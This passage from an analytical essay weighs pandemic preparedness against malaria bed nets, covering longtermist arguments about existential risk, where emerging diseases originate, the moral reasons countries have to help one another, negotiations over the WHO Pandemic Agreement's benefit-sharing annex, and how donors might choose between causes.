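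Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial here too, and aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, accept that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. An argument for moving the next billion dollars to preventing extinction doesn't show that every later billion should go there too.

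### Doubts about the risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will permanently destroy humanity's prospects within a century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a natural pandemic. His figure for engineered pandemics is over 200 times the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates that don't rely on the survey.

Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's reasons in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* and finds little support for either number. Disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a rat on a small, remote island. The worst outcome in the laboratory risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used was 80 million deaths. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but an expert Thorstad quotes thinks they never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad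 also disputes the claim that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to use anthrax, wanted to destroy humanity.

Thorstad's argument from COVID-19 is weaker. He doubts that 10,000 replays of it would include a single existential catastrophe, but as a commenter replied, the relevant test is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier. Another commenter noted that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023. Thorstad shows that Ord's estimate lacks good evidence, but not that the risk is negligible. Someone who gives Ord's figure a 1% chance of being right should still put the risk at 1 in 3,000 or more, over twice the highest estimate based on past attacks.

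A pandemic might also destroy civilisation without killing everyone. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal et al., 2023), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes two ways this could happen. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a lethal and highly contagious disease starts in several travel hubs, and essential services break down because people are justifiably afraid. In a "stealth" pandemic, a fast-spreading virus with a long incubation period, like HIV's, infects most of humanity. The summary on LessWrong adds that rapid vaccines and standard N95 masks would reliably fail against both.

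The wildfire scenario requires a disease that keeps spreading even when most people stay at home. The first British lockdown cut transmission by roughly 80%, enough to stop a virus that each infected person would otherwise pass to fewer than five others. A stricter lockdown with good masks might cut it by 90% or more, enough to stop almost any known disease. People who fear for their lives would also have strong reasons to keep food and power supplies running, but fear has also driven essential workers away. By November 2014, staff deaths and desertions had shut 94 health centres, or 23%, in Guinea's Ebola-affected districts.

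A stealth pandemic is harder to rule out, because lockdowns can't help until somebody notices the disease. The virus would have to combine the worst features of several known diseases, and there is little public evidence on whether anyone could make it. Routine sequencing could reveal it early, but it is less clear what governments should then do for people already infected.

### Doubts about the value of the future

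Even if the risk is high, the future may be worth less than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity could survive pathogens and still die out from something else. Today's spending is also unlikely to reduce risk in distant centuries. If the total risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to last about 1 ÷ r more centuries. At a 20% risk, that is five centuries, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume 16,000.

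If the $250 billion reduces biological risk by 1% in this century only, the cost per life-year becomes $25 × r ÷ b, where b is this century's risk of extinction from pathogens. At a total risk of 20%, the estimates from past attacks and wars then give a cost of $36,000 to $100,000 per life-year, up from $18 to $50. At a total risk of 1%, they give $1,800 to $5,000. The survey gives $250 to $10,000 at the higher risk. (Thorstad's own upper figure is $1,000, because he starts from a 0.5% chance of extinction where the original has 0.05%.)

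Removing one existential risk is less valuable when the total risk is higher, because another catastrophe is more likely to cut the future short. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If those risks stayed the same every century, the programme would cost $125 per life-year, slightly more than bed nets. Ord's estimates therefore favour preparedness by a wide margin only if humanity later becomes much safer.

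Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people. Birth rates are falling, and he cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if current trends continue. If 30 billion more people each lived 100 years, the cost based on the estimates from past attacks and wars would rise to between $60,000 and $170,000 per life-year, even without any other risk of extinction.

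Ord replied in the comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that uncertainty about how long humanity will last makes its expected future longer. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years, and if humanity has even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, that chance alone adds about as much to its expected future as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume in total. He also thinks that the number of people Earth could support is a better guide to the distant future than today's birth rates extended for millions of years. Both points are reasonable, but they make the result depend on a small chance of a very long or populous future. Ord suggested that a better criticism might question whether we should compare such prospects by their expected value at all.

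### Tiny chances of vast value

The forum essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* openly relies on such small chances. It accepts that Thorstad's corrections might make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, but argues that this hardly matters because the number of possible future people is so large. If there is a 0.01% chance of a future with 10⁵² happy people, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ is worth 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

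On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor who adds $1 million to the $250 billion programme has about a 1 in 550 billion chance of preventing extinction. Spending the same money on bed nets would save about 250 people. The preparedness gift will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but on their main estimate of the number of future lives, it is worth 1.8 trillion expected lives.

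A low probability is no reason by itself to ignore a risk, and people sensibly wear seat belts even though the chance of a crash is small. But we know roughly how much a seat belt helps from accident statistics. In the essay's calculation, anyone can reverse the ranking by imagining a larger future, without learning anything about pathogens or how to stop them. The essay also allows some chance of infinitely many happy minds. As one commenter objected, that chance exists whatever we do, so every option has infinite expected value and the comparison no longer helps anyone choose. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their own argument may depend on how we treat very small probabilities.

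### What people alive now would gain

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and think these would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

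A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction saves about 181,500 of the 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely, which would make the measures much more cost-effective.

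The case for the pandemic measures alone is weaker. They account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, mainly for disease surveillance and ten years of the plan that Congress declined to fund. But pandemics have the lowest of the risk estimates that Shulman and Thornley use, at 3% a century (Ord's figure), compared with 5% for nuclear war and 10% for AI. To justify $300 billion by the same calculation, the pandemic measures would have to cut the risk of catastrophe this decade by about 0.046 percentage points, which is 15% of the pandemic risk on Ord's figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's attack and war figures imply only about a 0.02% chance per decade of a biological catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, so even eliminating that risk would not be enough.

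In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley give a better argument for the pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of occurring each year, cutting the chance by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion. The benefit only just exceeds the cost, and the cut of a fifth is a guess. But the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, and it leaves out the benefits to other countries.

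They also say governments shouldn't rely on the argument from future generations, because it would justify almost any sacrifice, such as cutting pensions to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject that. They expect policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce extinction risk almost as much as policies based on that argument.

None of this shows that a donor should prefer preparedness to nets. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If the reduction were 0.5 points, the cost would be $16,000 each, still about three times as much as with nets. Preparedness could save lives for less than nets do, without counting future people, if someone finds a much cheaper way to reduce the risk. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* mentions a proposed fund that would aim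 to cut extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion. At that price, it would save people alive today for $125 to $1,250 each. But the fund would have to reduce risk at least 100 times as cheaply as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme does, even using the survey's 2% estimate.

### AI and cheaper biotechnology

Cheaper biotechnology and AI could increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic. GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) predicted that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause one alone. If this made an extinction-level attack ten times as likely, prevention would cost a tenth as much per life-year saved.

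The evidence on how much AI adds to biological risk is still thin. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that existing studies were often speculative or weak in their methods, and did not suggest an immediate risk. But their review covered models from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Many sceptics had argued that textbook knowledge isn't enough without laboratory experience. In an interview with Wiblin, Richard Moulange discussed a newer test of whether AI can help with practical laboratory problems too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, so informed people still disagree about the danger.

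Shulman and Thornley combine two 2025 forecasts from the website Metaculus to get a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen cuts the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. This figure includes both attacks and accidents, with or without AI. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes the specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and organised groups. If they are right, safeguards on public AI models would address only part of the risk.

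### Which programmes rest on which argument

Some preparedness programmes make sense without any view about extinction, while others are hard to justify unless extreme pandemics are a real possibility.

| Programme | Most useful against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safer livestock farming | Ordinary pandemics | Stops infections from animals, but not deliberate attacks |
| Extra vaccine factories | Ordinary pandemics | Vaccines may come too late for the worst pathogens |
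| Sequencing for unknown pathogens | Both | Can find a new flu strain or a virus that spreads without symptoms |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs | Both | Don't need to match one particular pathogen |
| Reusable respirators and cleaner air | Both | Work against anything airborne |
| Screening of DNA orders | Extreme pandemics | Makes engineered pathogens harder to build |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | Extreme pandemics | Discourages states from developing weapons |
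| Refuges | Extreme pandemics | Help survivors rebuild after a collapse |

Programmes that work against both ordinary and extreme pandemics are the safest choice for someone unsure about the extreme risks. Snyder-Beattie, who now favours stockpiling respirators, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that they would cost about 50 cents per person per year if manufacturers could cut the price to $10 and each respirator lasted 20 years. Covering the whole United States would cost about $170 million a year, less than 2% of what the country spends on missile defence.

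A programme aimed mainly at extreme pandemics can still be worth funding if it is cheap. In 2017, the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Ord recommends raising the convention's budget to $80 million. A small reduction in the chance of a biological arms race could justify that sum even if we count only people alive today.

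Shulman and Thornley class refuges, by contrast, as goods that do little for the present generation, since they would shelter few people and matter mainly for rebuilding after a catastrophe. They think governments should fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them, which depends on how many voters longtermists can persuade to care about people who don't yet exist.

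## What countries owe one another when outbreaks begin in poorer regions

Only some new diseases start in poor tropical countries and spread to rich ones, though appeals for preparedness money often describe this as the general pattern. Where it holds, rich countries have a selfish reason to fund laboratories abroad, and the countries that host them can fairly ask what they get in return. The exceptions also affect what countries owe one another.

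### Where new diseases begin

Anyone mapping where new diseases emerge has to account for where people look for them. In *Global hotspots and correlates of emerging zoonotic diseases*, Allen, Murray and colleagues (2017) studied records of new diseases that came from wildlife. Before they adjusted for reporting effort, urban land was by far the best predictor of where a disease had emerged, probably because cities have more doctors and scientists. After the adjustment, the risk was highest in tropical forests with many mammal species and changing farmland. But no major land mass was free of risk, and cities in Europe and the United States remained near the high end of the scale.

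A much larger study, *The anthropogenic fingerprint on emerging infectious diseases* (Gibb, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to detection. It compiled 58,319 outbreaks of 32 diseases in 169 countries and found that most apparent hotspots reflected where people detect and report disease. Outbreaks were still more common where people and livestock live beside forests and fragmented habitats. However, diseases that pass directly from animals to people, such as Ebola and mpox, had few causes in common. Recent deforestation clearly affected only six of the 29 diseases tested, and for four of those six the risk was lower where more forest had been lost. This weakens the case for slowing deforestation as a general protection against pandemics, which was part of Bernstein and colleagues' $20 billion plan.

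Very few outbreaks become pandemics, and those few have begun in varied places. HIV came from central Africa, and COVID-19 was first detected in China. The 2009 influenza pandemic began in North America. Mena, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Origins of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in swine in Mexico*, sequenced 58 viruses from Mexican pigs and concluded that the pandemic virus had evolved in central Mexico, a region that experts had not considered a pandemic risk. The virus combined genes from viruses long found in North American pigs with genes from one that had appeared in European pigs in the late 1970s. Its ancestors reached Mexico in live pigs imported from the United States and probably from Europe.

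The next pandemic could start on an American dairy farm. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports 75 human infections with H5 bird flu in the United States since 2024, including three deaths. The four latest cases, in Oregon and Washington State, occurred during outbreaks on dairy farms. According to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), one of these patients was the first person known to have died after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. Nobody has found the virus spreading between people in the United States, and CDC still considers the risk to the public low.

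Laboratory accidents also happen in rich countries. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and describes SARS escapes in Singapore, Taiwan and China. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that 24 of the world's 38 laboratories with the highest safety rating in 2010 and 2011 were in the United States or Europe.

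Outbreaks in poor, remote places are easier to miss. Gibb and colleagues found that the odds of an outbreak being reported fall by a median of 32% for each extra hour's travel from the nearest health facility, so at three hours away they are about a third of what they would be beside one. They also cite an estimate that health workers may have missed up to half of all Ebola outbreaks. The strongest factual reason to help poorer countries is therefore that outbreaks there have more time to grow before anyone notices them.

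### Weakest-link protection

If each family on an island builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own house, the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so a rich family gains nothing by raising its stretch above its poorest neighbour's. Economists call this *weakest-link* protection, meaning that everyone's safety depends on whoever does the least.

A disease can be eradicated only if every country has enough immune people to stop it from spreading. If each infected person would infect five others if nobody were immune, the share needed is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Suppose 99 countries of equal size reach 95% and one reaches 60%. Average immunity is almost 95%, but the disease survives in the last country and can return to the others if they stop vaccinating. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia, and rich countries could not safely end routine vaccination for good until Somalia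 had eliminated the disease.

Every country's ability to detect outbreaks affects how many escape, so detection is not a true weakest-link problem, though diplomats often apply that idea to outbreaks. *Framing health and foreign policy* quotes the common argument that global health security is "only as strong as its weakest link". Suppose ten countries each have one dangerous outbreak per century. Nine of them stop 90% of their outbreaks and the tenth stops 40%, so an average of 1.5 outbreaks escape per century. Bringing the tenth country up to 90% would prevent 0.5 escapes, but bringing the other nine up to 95% would prevent almost as many, 0.45. If the tenth country had only a tenth as many outbreaks as each of the others, helping it would prevent just 0.05. Money should therefore go where it prevents the most escapes, which need not be the least capable country.

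A capable country can also be the weak link. Chinese officials concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, and the United States and Britain both did badly against COVID-19 despite topping a global index of preparedness. Other countries can still protect themselves after an outbreak spreads abroad, as New Zealand did by using border controls to keep COVID-19 deaths very low until most adults had been vaccinated. Vaccine research depends on the best performer rather than the worst, because one laboratory's vaccine can protect everyone if it is shared.

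The idea is still a good argument for outside funding of surveillance. Sharma and colleagues point out that a poor country may not see genetic sequencing as worthwhile when the local threat seems low, even though it costs far less than the worldwide losses it could prevent. They conclude that other countries should help to pay. But this shows only that helping would be prudent, and a country may owe more than prudence requires.

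### Four reasons to help

*Rescue* is the simplest moral reason to help. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that we should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins our clothes. More generally, he argued, we should prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On this view, neither distance nor the presence of others who could help reduces the duty.

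In Congo, a child with malaria and a child with Ebola have the same claim to help, so the money should go wherever it saves more lives, whether or not the disease might reach Europe. GiveWell expects the nets it funds there to avert one death for every $4,100, and preparedness spending would have to match that.

Saving lives can justify a lot of foreign aid even if, as many people think, a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. The US Department of Transportation now values a life at more than $13 million when it assesses safety measures. If the US government gave a foreign life just 1% of that weight, it should be willing to pay up to about $130,000 to save one, which is many times what it costs to save a life with malaria nets.

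Finance ministers most often hear the argument from *mutual advantage*, that each country should help others because it gains too. For example, *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* notes that vaccinating people against COVID-19 in one country may prevent new variants that would harm others. This argument can persuade a government that feels no duty to foreigners, but it justifies paying only as much as the government expects its own people to gain.

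Suppose a rich country has $10 million for one of two projects. A laboratory beside a busy airport abroad would prevent 200 deaths there and save the rich country an expected $50 million. A malaria net campaign in a remote province would prevent 2,000 deaths but bring the rich country nothing. The country would choose the laboratory if it were acting for mutual advantage, and the nets if it were acting on a duty to rescue. Congress approved $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, after the disease had reached Texas, but it has never held an emergency vote on that scale for malaria.

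*Fairness* applies when a country is harmed by doing something that protects others. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, which scientists in Botswana and South Africa had identified quickly. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch researchers then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, and by 1 December at least 23 countries had detected it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States did so at the end of the month, but by then southern Africa had lost much of its summer tourist season.

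Governments are entitled to protect their people, and they knew little about Omicron in the first few days. But even a justified travel ban leaves the country that reported the outbreak to bear the cost of a warning that helps everyone. Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country $500 million in lost trade and tourism and brings it $100 million in benefits, while the rest of the world gains $5 billion. Without compensation, the country loses $400 million by reporting. A payment of $450 million would leave it $50 million better off and still leave the rest of the world with a gain of $4.55 billion.

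This money would not necessarily go to the poorest people. South Africa could detect Omicron early because it had excellent laboratories, which many poorer countries lack. Fairness could even require payments to the United States if other countries banned its farm exports after it reported bird flu.

*Responsibility* applies to a country or organisation that helped cause the outbreak or the weakness that let it spread. In 2010, United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN apologised in 2016 and proposed a $400 million aid plan, but donors provided only a small part of the money. This case is unusually clear because investigators could trace the infection to a single camp with poor sanitation.

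Responsibility for the 2009 flu pandemic is harder to assign. Pig exporters in the United States and Europe were part of the cause, but so were the Mexican farms that bought the pigs, and neither could have foreseen the result. By contrast, American officials already know that bird flu is in dairy cattle and that better precautions on farms would reduce the danger. If a pandemic began on those farms and spread to Malawi, the United States would owe Malawi practical help as well as sympathy.

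Rich countries also contribute to some disease risks through climate change. Gibb and colleagues linked long-term changes in rainfall to outbreaks of eight diseases, and outbreaks of several, including dengue, were more common where the climate had become drier. They found no comparable pattern for the directly transmitted diseases that pose the greater pandemic threat, so climate change is a better reason for rich countries to fund dengue control than pandemic preparedness.

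Donors can also incur a responsibility by ending aid suddenly. A donor that persuades a health ministry to build a laboratory that depends on foreign money, then withdraws the money within weeks, leaves the ministry worse off than if it had planned to pay for the laboratory itself from the start. The donor may not have to pay forever, but it owes the ministry notice and time to find other funds.

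The four reasons would send the same government's money to different places, and they set different limits on how much it should give:

| Reason | Strongest claim | Limit on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | The place where money saves the most lives | What the giver can spare without a comparable loss |
| Mutual advantage | A place whose outbreaks are likely to reach the giver | The giver's own expected gain |
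| Fairness | A country that lost trade or travel by reporting | The cost it bore for others |
| Responsibility | A country harmed by the giver's actions | The giver's share of the damage |

A government that publicly justifies aid by mutual advantage will find it hard to defend malaria aid when budgets are tight. But if it appeals only to a duty to rescue people in danger, it has no special reason to fund outbreak surveillance unless surveillance saves lives as cheaply as bed nets do.

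### The duty to report and the duty to share

The International Health Regulations, the main international law on outbreaks, bind almost every country. A government must tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event could become an international emergency. Governments must also report any human infection with a new type of influenza, and the United States reported its recent bird flu cases under this rule even after announcing its withdrawal from WHO.

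Countries' obligations in return are much vaguer than the duty to report an outbreak. Article 44 commits them to collaborate "to the extent possible" on detection, technical help and money, but sets no amount. Article 43 requires them to keep travel and trade restrictions to what is necessary and to explain their reasons to WHO. No court or fund compensates a country when others break these rules.

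Indonesia challenged this arrangement in 2007. It had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and had been sending virus samples to laboratories in WHO's network. When it learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that most Indonesians could not afford, it stopped sending samples. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that countries that supplied viruses should share in the benefits.

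Refusing to share was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because researchers use recent samples to track mutations and update vaccines. But Indonesia had a good case on grounds of fairness, and its refusal led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Companies that use WHO's influenza network now together pay about $28 million a year. Large vaccine makers that receive samples also promise WHO part of their output in a pandemic, for example by donating at least 10% of it. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

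Poorer countries had good reason to want something similar for coronaviruses. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had signed contracts for most of the early supply, and India had suspended exports during its own epidemic.

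Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in the *Lancet Infectious Diseases* that fully vaccinating 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021, the target WHO had set, would have averted about 600,000 more deaths, roughly as many as malaria causes in a year. Some of the gap would have remained even with enough doses, because health systems had too few staff and some people did not want the vaccine. But rich countries were already offering boosters to healthy young adults while many elderly Africans had not been offered a first dose. A government can reasonably vaccinate its own old people first, but it is much harder to justify using a dose to reduce a young citizen's tiny risk when the same dose could save a 70-year-old abroad.

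### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, governments tried to write down what they owed one another. On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It can't take effect yet, because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex covering *pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (PABS), and at least 60 must then ratify it.

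Article 12 of the text that WHO (2025) submitted to its members already sets out the basic exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. At least half of that share would be free, and the rest would be sold at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

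How much this would help depends on who is vaccinated first. Suppose manufacturers produce enough vaccine for 500 million people a month, so that WHO's 20% covers 100 million. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have about 3.7 billion people. If a tenth of them are over 60, WHO could cover this group in less than four months, but covering 70% of the whole population would take more than two years. The 20% could therefore prevent many deaths from a disease like COVID-19, but would be far too little for one that also killed the young.

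Other articles are weaker. A country only has to "consider" setting aside part of its vaccine purchases for others. Companies would share their technology on "mutually agreed" terms. According to Dawn, negotiators added that phrase because countries with large drug industries opposed compulsory transfers.

Most of the disagreement over the annex concerns when a company becomes bound to share. In July 2026, African countries proposed a "federated" system and the European Union a "hybrid" one. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds a good deal of common ground. Both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample, so that others could trace its use. They differ on who controls the data:

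| | African federated model | European hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Location of genetic data | With the country or region that supplied it | In existing databases that meet common standards |
| Access | Users register, accept the terms and receive the results of an analysis | Several routes, including open databases |
| Start of companies' obligations | Before access | Depends on the type of user and whether there is an emergency |
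| Main danger | Slower research | Companies use the data without owing anything |

The African proposal would require a manufacturer to sign a contract with WHO before seeing any data, promising 10% of its products free and another 10% at cost. Its supporters dispute that this would cause delays. They say a similar European system for human genetic data answers queries in about five to 30 minutes (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). That is fast enough for a single query, but scientists tracking a new virus often want to download thousands of sequences and compare them with their own.

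The hybrid model suits scientists better, since they already use many databases. But Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, told Cullinan that the model would let users avoid benefit-sharing by getting sequences anonymously. Her concern is reasonable, because once scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus online in January 2020, companies could begin designing vaccines without asking anyone for a sample.

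Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, proposes a way round this. Governments would require any company that wants to sell pandemic products to have a contract with WHO, wherever it got its data. Scientists could then share sequences freely, and companies would still have to share their vaccines. This looks better than either model in theory, but it depends on rich countries changing their laws, and companies could still sell without a contract in any large market that stayed outside the agreement.

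Negotiators also disagree about outbreaks that never become pandemics. Some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without promising products in return, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network. One delegate from a developing country said their government would not accept a duty to share samples on those terms. Article 12 requires the annex to cover international emergencies short of a pandemic but sets no minimum share of products for them. A country like Congo, which has far more experience of Ebola than of pandemics, could send samples for years without receiving the 20%.

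In May 2026, WHO's members missed their deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and gave themselves another year, until the World Health Assembly of May 2027. The latest round of talks ended on 13 November, and the Brazilian co-chair reported substantial progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments again promised to meet the deadline. Even a finished annex would do little for a poor country until enough manufacturers had signed contracts.

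### Whose fears preparedness serves

Critics argue that preparedness mainly protects rich countries from poor ones. *Framing health and foreign policy* found that fear of pandemics was the most frequent security argument in the policy documents it reviewed. *A Global Public Goods Approach to the Health of Migrants* notes that rich countries have been willing to respond when a disease threatens them. Foreign donors have pledged about $2.9 billion for a single Ebola outbreak in Congo, where malaria kills about 70,000 people a year.

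Low-income governments have very little money of their own for health, and a target set in Geneva does not give them more. A health minister in one of these countries might reasonably ask why she should train staff to look for a virus that may never appear while children die of a parasite her clinics can already treat. She would be right to object if donors made her choose between the two.

But nearly all the deaths that Fan and colleagues expect from influenza pandemics are outside high-income countries, so it would be wrong to call pandemics a rich-country problem. The criticism is more convincing when aimed at particular kinds of preparedness. A sequencing laboratory in Malawi gives the whole world an early warning, but the warning is most useful to countries that can buy vaccines. If Malawians have to wait a year for theirs, the laboratory has protected Americans better than Malawians.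 African negotiators therefore have a practical reason as well as a moral one for refusing to separate surveillance from access to vaccines. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Indonesia told the November meeting that no country wants its pandemic response "to depend on charity".

Defenders of preparedness reply that clinics and laboratories serve both purposes. Some of the best evidence comes from Gibb and colleagues, who found that access to health care was the most consistent influence on where people reported outbreaks, across diseases with very different causes. For a typical disease in their data, 23% of the population at risk lived more than two hours from a health facility. Staff at a new clinic there could treat malaria every day and also notice an unusual cluster of deaths.

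Their study compares places, however, and did not test the effect of building a clinic. A nurse without access to a laboratory may also mistake Ebola for malaria, since both begin with fever. The reply works best for basic services such as community health workers, sample transport and general laboratories. It works badly for a high-security laboratory in the capital that handles only rare viruses, or for a vaccine stockpile in Europe.

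A useful test of a preparedness investment is whether local people would use it in a year without an outbreak. Nigeria's polio workers met this test because they were already working on polio before they helped to stop Ebola in Lagos in 2014. Donors who apply the test will spend less on specialised equipment and more on ordinary health care, and some of that spending will not appear in preparedness budgets.

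### Whether governments or private donors should pay

Most of these obligations fall on governments, because governments ban flights, sign vaccine contracts and promise to collaborate under international law. A private donor in Boston did none of these things, so she owes South Africa no compensation for the Omicron travel bans, though as a voter she can press her government to pay.

A donor in a high-income country gains from preparedness, like everyone else, and fairness may require her to pay a share of it. If people in high-income countries paid the whole $15 billion that the G20 panel requested each year, each person would pay about $12 a year. Most would pay through taxes, but a donor could cover her share many times over with a single gift of $1,000.

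The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people need only do their fair share of what morality asks of everyone, even if others fail to do theirs. A variation on Peter Singer's drowning child example makes this hard to accept. Suppose two adults come across two drowning children, and one adult walks away. The other has done her share after saving one child, but few people would think she could leave the second to drown. Similarly, if governments neglect preparedness and people will die as a result, a donor may still have a reason to help.

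A private donor's strongest reason to help with outbreaks in poorer regions is to rescue people in danger, and that reason applies just as strongly to a child with malaria. It supports saving as many people as she can, whatever threatens them. The reasons specific to outbreaks, which are mutual advantage, fairness and responsibility, are mostly reasons for governments to pay. So the obligation countries share does not make preparedness a better use of her money than bed nets.

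A government's duty to fund preparedness may make it a worse cause for a donor, if her gift lets the government avoid that duty. If she gives $10 million to a national laboratory and the government then cuts its own contribution by $6 million, the laboratory gains only $4 million. The same thing can happen with bed nets, but it is a particular danger when a government has promised to fund something and would rather not.

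A donor can reduce this danger by paying for work that makes governments more likely to meet their obligations. Small delegations in Geneva need lawyers who can read a draft vaccine contract, and economists could design insurance that automatically pays a country when others close their borders to it. If $2 million of such work had a 2% chance of securing a $450 million payment for a country that reported an outbreak, the expected transfer would be $9 million. Not all of the money would save lives, because it would go into a government's budget, so the donor would still have to compare its benefits with those of spending $2 million on bed nets.

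## How the comparison should guide donors, careers and governments

A donor, a biologist and a health minister could agree on every estimate of deaths and costs and still be right to choose different causes. The donor can buy bed nets at a known price, but few preparedness projects are looking for small gifts. The biologist may have skills that preparedness groups struggle to hire. The minister controls clinics and salaries, and answers to people who are far more likely to catch malaria this year than a new virus.

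### A decision table for a donor

A donor's choice between bed nets and a preparedness project should depend on the project's estimated cost per life saved, her tolerance for weak evidence, the weight she gives to future people, and what other funders will do. The table below uses two values for each factor.

The comparison uses two figures for the cost of saving a life through preparedness. The first, $20,000, is close to the forum estimate for broad programmes. The second, $1,000, is only a rough estimate for an unusually promising project.

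How much of such an estimate she believes depends on how willing she is to accept weak evidence. Professional funders disagree about this too. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how staff at Coefficient and GiveWell assessed a sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but for Coefficient's own global health grants, many of them riskier bets on policy and research, Coefficient's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Pandemic projects are even harder to check, so the table compares a donor who believes the whole estimate with one who believes a tenth of it.

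A donor who gives future people no extra weight uses a multiplier of 1. The other value, 10, is the top of the range implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, excluding their survey. The multiplier of 10 makes sense only for projects that reduce the risk of extinction, so it doesn't apply to safer poultry farms.

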